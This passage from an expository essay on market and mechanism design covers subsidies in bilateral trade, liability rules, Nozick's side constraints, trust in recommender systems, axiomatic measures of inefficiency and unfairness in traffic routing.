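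The platform first builds up a reserve by charging buyers more than it pays sellers. It then spends the reserve by paying sellers slightly more than it charges buyers. This helps when a buyer's and a seller's values are so close together that only a very precise single price would suit both, because the platform can instead offer each of them a slightly different price that they will accept.

This benefit depends on posted prices and on the platform not knowing how traders' values are distributed. Bei and colleagues show that with independent values, known distributions and Bayesian incentive compatibility, any trading rule that balances the budget on average can also balance it in every case. Requiring balance only on average therefore does not raise the second best.

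### Money from outside

An outside subsidy raises the share of first-best gains that a designer can guarantee for every distribution of values. Bei and colleagues calculate that share for a subsidy measured as a percentage of first-best gains. The last column applies the same budget condition to one buyer and one seller with uniform values.

| Subsidy, as a share of first-best gains | Guaranteed share of gains | Share with uniform values |
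|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 84.4% |
| 1% | 56.6% | 84.9% |
| 10% | 73.5% | 88.6% |
| 50% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A 1 percent subsidy raises the guaranteed share by 6.6 percentage points, but it adds only half a point in the uniform case. The return also falls quickly as the subsidy grows, with each further unit raising the guaranteed gains by about 3.9 units at a subsidy of 1 percent but by less than 0.6 at 25 percent.

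These subsidies are averages, and a sponsor may also care about the largest subsidy it might have to pay. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, minimize the worst-case deficit when trade must be efficient, honesty must be a dominant strategy, and nobody who knows their own value can expect to lose. With uniform values, the standard efficient mechanism charges the buyer the seller's cost s and pays the seller the buyer's value b, so the deficit is b − s, which can reach 1. Their mechanism lowers the maximum to 1/4, although the average remains 1/6.

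It does this with extra charges that average zero. The buyer pays an extra amount equal to how far the seller's cost falls below 1/2, minus 1/8. The seller pays an extra amount equal to how far the buyer's value exceeds 1/2, minus 1/8. Nobody's extra charge depends on their own report, so honesty remains the best choice. When b is 1 and s is 0, each pays an extra 3/8, and the deficit falls from 1 to 1/4. The guarantee holds only before people know each other's values, since a buyer with value 0 who meets a seller with cost 0 pays 3/8 and gains nothing.

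### Promising less than the default

A designer without a subsidy could instead promise each partner only a fraction λ of what their share is worth to them. No published result on this appears to exist, but the calculation for two partners with uniform values covers it. A promise of λ times the value of a share r has the same effect as a full promise on a share of λr. The condition for the first best becomes

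λ²(r₁² + r₂²) ≤ 2/3.

With a sole owner, the first best is possible if the owner is promised at most a fraction λ = √(2/3), about 82 percent, of the object's value and the buyer is promised no loss. Promising the owner the full value loses 16 percent of the gains. As with the tolerances in the recommender system, how much a partial promise recovers depends on how far the full promise is from being compatible with the first best.

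The law sometimes weakens an owner's protection in another way. Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or damage another person's property if they pay a set amount. Without a deal, the other person therefore chooses whether the owner ends up with the object or the payment. Segal and Whinston, in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, show that with two people and an undivided property right, the subsidy needed for the first best equals the expected gain from bargaining, which is 1/6 when values are uniform on [0, 1]. If the other person may instead take the object for 1/2, expected welfare without bargaining is 5/8, compared with 2/3 at the first best, so the subsidy needed falls to 1/24. But an owner who values the object at 0.9 may then lose it for 0.5.

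Segal and Whinston find that 1/2, the owner's average value, is also the best price in the uniform case when bargaining gets no outside subsidy. A price close to 0 or 1 gives a lower second best than full ownership by one side, so moving slightly away from full ownership can make the outcome worse.

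## Is a high ratio a reason to drop the guarantee?

A liability rule can raise total welfare by letting someone pay 0.5 to take an object that its owner values at 0.9. Some people would accept such losses if the total gain were large enough. Others would reject them whatever the gain, or doubt that the gain would last once owners started to protect themselves.

### Weighing welfare against individual claims

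A utilitarian judges a rule by total welfare. If the total counts everything that matters, any ratio above 1 is a reason to drop the guarantee, and the size of the ratio only shows how much there is to gain. But models leave things out, such as the worry of people who know they could lose without the guarantee. A utilitarian has to weigh the measured loss against these unmeasured benefits of the guarantee, and a high ratio makes it less likely that the benefits outweigh the loss.

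A planner can also value equality without giving individual guarantees. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, study rules that maximize the sum of u^(1−α)/(1−α), where u is each person's utility and α measures the planner's aversion to inequality. At α = 0, the rule maximizes total utility. At α = 1, it maximizes the sum of log u instead, which gives proportional fairness. As α grows, the rule approaches max-min fairness. The table applies their bound to ten people who have the same maximum utility and a convex set of achievable utilities.

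| Aversion to inequality, α | Largest loss of welfare | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 1.51 |
| 1 | 47% | 1.88 |
| 2 | 56% | 2.29 |
| Without limit | 67% | 3.03 |

The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected this kind of weighing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks why some people should not bear burdens that benefit others more, since each of us accepts a visit to the dentist to avoid worse pain later. He answers that the dentist's patient gets the benefit, whereas no "social entity" exists that could be compensated for a sacrifice one person makes for another. He therefore treats rights as *side constraints*, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however valuable. On this view, no ratio is high enough to justify dropping a guarantee that protects a right.

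The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* offers utilitarians a reply to Nozick that doesn't require belief in a social entity. They can hold that it is rational to minimize costs no matter who bears them, and that a visit to the dentist is the special case in which only one person is affected. To block this reply, Nozick needs the further claim that costs and benefits can be balanced only within one life. Even if that is true, it shows only that nobody has to make the sacrifice. He also has to show that imposing it wrongs the person, and the article finds his case for this suggestive but not compelling.

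Nozick's constraints protect people from what others do to them, so they support only some of the guarantees in this field. They protect an owner from being forced to sell and a villager from being forced to pay for a drain. They don't support a guaranteed fair share that the planner can deliver only by taking property from its owners.

Nozick is less clear about compensation. In one chapter he allows people to infringe others' rights without consent if they pay those people enough to leave them no worse off. This resembles individual rationality with payments, as when Ben pays Ana 3 so that plan X can go ahead. But he also writes there that such a system "embodies the use of persons as means".

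He also leaves open whether the constraints give way when the alternative is a "catastrophic moral horror". In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) report that some philosophers who accept such constraints let them give way to avoid a catastrophe. *Deontologists Can Be Moderate* describes a version of this view that permits one murder if it would prevent a million comparable murders.

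A welfare ratio does not depend on how much is at stake, so it cannot show whether such a threshold has been reached. The ratio of about 6.2 in the recommender example with a nearly certain default could reflect only a better choice of music. In the kidney simulation with 16 hospitals, the ratio was only 1.008, but the loss averaged 0.73 transplants per pool.

### When people can leave

Market designers often defend guarantees on practical grounds. People who expect to lose stay away, so the unconstrained optimum may not be available. If Ana can refuse any plan, even a designer who has promised nothing cannot impose X and picks Y, so the guarantee does not reduce welfare.

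If Ana might refuse X, the answer depends on the probability q that she does. When she refuses, both people get the default, for a total of 6, so announcing X gives an expected total of 10 − 4q. This is lower than Y's total of 8 if q is above one half.

The damage participants do by leaving depends on what they take with them. A hospital that withholds its easy-to-match pairs takes away donors whom other hospitals' patients need. This is why withholding reduced transplants by about 16 times as much as the guarantee did in the 16-hospital simulation. A user who leaves a recommender system takes away very little, because the remaining users can still do the exploring.

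In the example where the default almost always yields 1, long-run welfare was about 6.5 without the guarantee and 1.05 with it. Even if nine in ten users left in protest and used the default on their own, average welfare across everyone would still be about 1.5, as long as enough users remained to explore. The market designer's argument is therefore weak for this recommender system, though it is strong for kidney exchange.

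The unconstrained optimum can also be achievable because people do not refuse it. Bahar and colleagues mention systems that decide for their users, and users who do not know the alternatives or find comparing them too much work. Other schemes are compulsory. A government can tax a village to pay for a drain, so the ratio of over 1,000 for a village of 100 people compares two options that the government has.

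The disagreement with Nozick is also sharpest here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only state he defends does not tax people even to protect their rights. He would accept that the village loses a useful drain, but not that this loss justifies forcing anyone to contribute.

### A condition of trust

Bahar and colleagues defend the guarantee as necessary for users' trust, but they let its strength vary with the setting. The strictest version, the delegate guarantee, comes from the legal idea of a *fiduciary duty*, which requires someone to use all their knowledge in a client's interest. They think relaxing it may be impossible in banking or health care. In many other settings, they expect planners to accept a weaker guarantee to increase welfare, and they think authorities might impose one in some domains.

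Trust could matter because users who lose it leave, which a service could test. It could also matter because a trusted adviser has obligations to the client, so betraying them secretly is wrong even if nobody leaves. Bahar and colleagues' model includes neither a loss of trust nor its effect on use, so their welfare ratios cannot show which reason matters more.

Nozick's remarks on using people bear on the second reason. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he writes that a person is used as a means if they gain enough from a deal to accept it without knowing the other party's purposes, but would refuse if they knew them. This fits an incentive-compatible recommender system that hides which users are exploring, because an explorer who learned that the recommendation was a trial with a lower expected reward would refuse it. But a user who knows how the system works and accepts the odds has arguably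 consented. Nozick leaves such questions to moral philosophy and limits political philosophy mainly to physical aggression.

The guarantee that holds on average only partly addresses this worry, because a user who learned that the draw had picked a worse option would have the same complaint.

### Measuring inefficiency without comparing people

Every welfare ratio assumes that utilities can be added across people, that zero utility is meaningful, and that it does not matter who bears the loss. Measuring utility in money or minutes of travel can justify the first assumption, and a natural zero, such as no trade in a market, can justify the second. Neither holds when each person's preferences determine their utilities only up to a choice of scale and starting point. The third is a moral position that a planner can relax using α.

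In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) look for a measure that satisfies seven axioms and needs only each person's preferences over outcomes and lotteries.

1. If everyone likes one outcome at least as much as another and someone likes it more, it is less inefficient (with an exception for infinite values).
2. Reordering the people changes nothing.
3. The inefficiency of a lottery is the average inefficiency of its outcomes.
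4. Adding or removing other outcomes does not change the difference between two outcomes, provided that each person's best outcome and worst undominated outcome stay the same. An outcome is *undominated* if no alternative or lottery is better for someone and worse for nobody.
5. If two unrelated groups are considered together, the preferences in one do not affect comparisons that concern only the other.
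6. Considering several copies of the same group together does not change the difference between two outcomes.
7. Some outcome has an inefficiency of zero.

They prove that only one measure satisfies all seven axioms, apart from the choice of unit. It scales each person's utility so that their worst undominated outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1, then averages over people. An outcome's inefficiency is the amount by which its average falls short of the highest possible. Because this is a difference, the zero of the original utility scale has no effect. Dropping any axiom allows other measures. For example, multiplying the inefficiency by 2^n for a group of n people violates only the sixth axiom.

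For Ana and Ben, only X and Y are undominated. Ana's scaled utility is 0 under X and 1 under Y, and Ben's is the reverse. Both plans average 1/2, so both have zero inefficiency, and the guarantee loses no welfare by this measure. Multiplying Ben's reward under X by a hundred would not change any of these numbers. With two people like Ben and one like Ana, X would average 2/3 and Y 1/3. So when there are only two undominated plans, the measure counts how many people prefer each one.

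The result also depends on which other plans exist. Suppose a third plan would give Ana 6 and Ben 0. Ana's utilities now range from 0 to 6 and Ben's from 0 to 10, so the average normalized utility is 0.50 for X and 0.53 for Y, which makes Y the efficient plan. The fourth axiom allows this because the new plan changes Ana's best outcome and Ben's worst undominated outcome.

Gonczarowski and Segev apply the measure to handing out n objects to n people without money. *Random serial dictatorship* puts people in random order and lets each take their favorite remaining object. Its worst-case inefficiency is at most ln 2, so people lose on average at most about 69 percent of the distance between their best and worst undominated outcomes. Any mechanism that asks people only to rank the objects has a worst case of at least 1/2 − 1/(2n), so none can improve on random serial dictatorship's worst case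 by more than 28 percent. Gonczarowski and Segev accept that others may dispute their axioms.

### Guarantees and forecasts

A designer can rely on a worst-case ratio without knowing the distribution, which is most useful when the ratio is low. For example, Liu and colleagues proved in 2026 that with one buyer and one seller whose values are independent, the second best achieves at least half of the first-best gains for any two distributions. A high worst-case ratio proves only that the welfare loss is large in some problems. It is then useful as a warning to look for features such as a safe default alongside alternatives with rare large prizes.

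Bertsimas and colleagues see another use for a bound that holds for every problem. It lets the parties choose α once, before anyone knows whom the rule will favor. A manager could instead use past data to choose how much fairness to require. But in US air traffic, where conditions vary and airlines have competing interests, the researchers doubt that the airlines would accept a balance that changed with each problem's data.

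A worst-case ratio is a poor forecast of the typical ratio. In kidney exchange with rings of up to three pairs, the worst-case ratio is 2, while the simulated ratios were between 1.008 and 1.024. But a worst case need not be strange or rare. Bertsimas and colleagues come very close to their bounds, for any α, with ordinary networks of short and long flows.

An average can predict the loss only if the assumed distribution is right. For ten options with exponential rewards, replacing the uncertain default with a sure one raised the ratio from 1.16 to 2.8. An average can also hide a rare but very large loss. If the ratio is 1 for 99 problems and 100 for one other, the average is just under 2.

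### How unfair is the welfare optimum?

The welfare ratio measures how much welfare is lost by protecting people, but not how badly the welfare optimum treats the people whom a guarantee would protect. To measure that, Bertsimas and colleagues compare the lowest utility that anyone receives with the highest level that everyone could have at once. In the worst case under their rules, the lowest utility as a share of that level shrinks like 1/n at α = 1 but only like 1/√n at α = 2.

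Suppose, for example, that drivers can choose between a long road that always takes 1.8 hours and a short road that takes x hours when a fraction x of drivers use it. If drivers choose for themselves, all of them take the short road and travel for 1 hour. Average travel time is lowest when 90 percent take the short road, which then takes 0.9 hours, and 10 percent take the long one. This cuts the average by 1 percent, to 0.99 hours, but the drivers on the long road travel 80 percent longer than they would if everyone chose freely.

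Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, compare three measures of unfairness.

| Measure | What it compares | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded unfairness | Longest time with shortest time | 2 |
| User equilibrium unfairness | Longest time with the time when drivers choose for themselves | 1.8 |
| Average unfairness | Average time with shortest time | 1.1 |

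The second measure is closest to individual rationality because it uses the outcome without a planner as the default. If the long road took 1 hour instead of 1.8, the optimum would send half the drivers along each road. The longest time would still be twice the shortest, but nobody would travel for more than the default of 1 hour, so guaranteeing the default would not reduce social welfare.

Su and colleagues prove that the three measures have the same worst case for optimal traffic. If travel times are polynomials of degree d in the amount of traffic, with no negative coefficients, that worst case is d + 1. A standard formula for road delays has degree four, so its worst case is 5. But for any traffic pattern that is not perfectly fair, average unfairness is lower than loaded unfairness.

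They call worst-case measures brittle because a single driver with a very long trip can determine the result. They also show that capping average unfairness allows a total delay at least as low as applying the same cap to loaded unfairness. In their tests on four road networks, the delay was lower at every cap except for one data point.

The lower delay comes from protecting the worst-off drivers less. In the example, a cap of 1.1 on average unfairness allows the optimum, which puts a tenth of the drivers on the long road. The same cap on loaded unfairness keeps everyone on the short road and adds 1 percent to the average travel time. An individual guarantee is meant to protect the drivers sent down the long road, so a cap on average unfairness cannot replace it.
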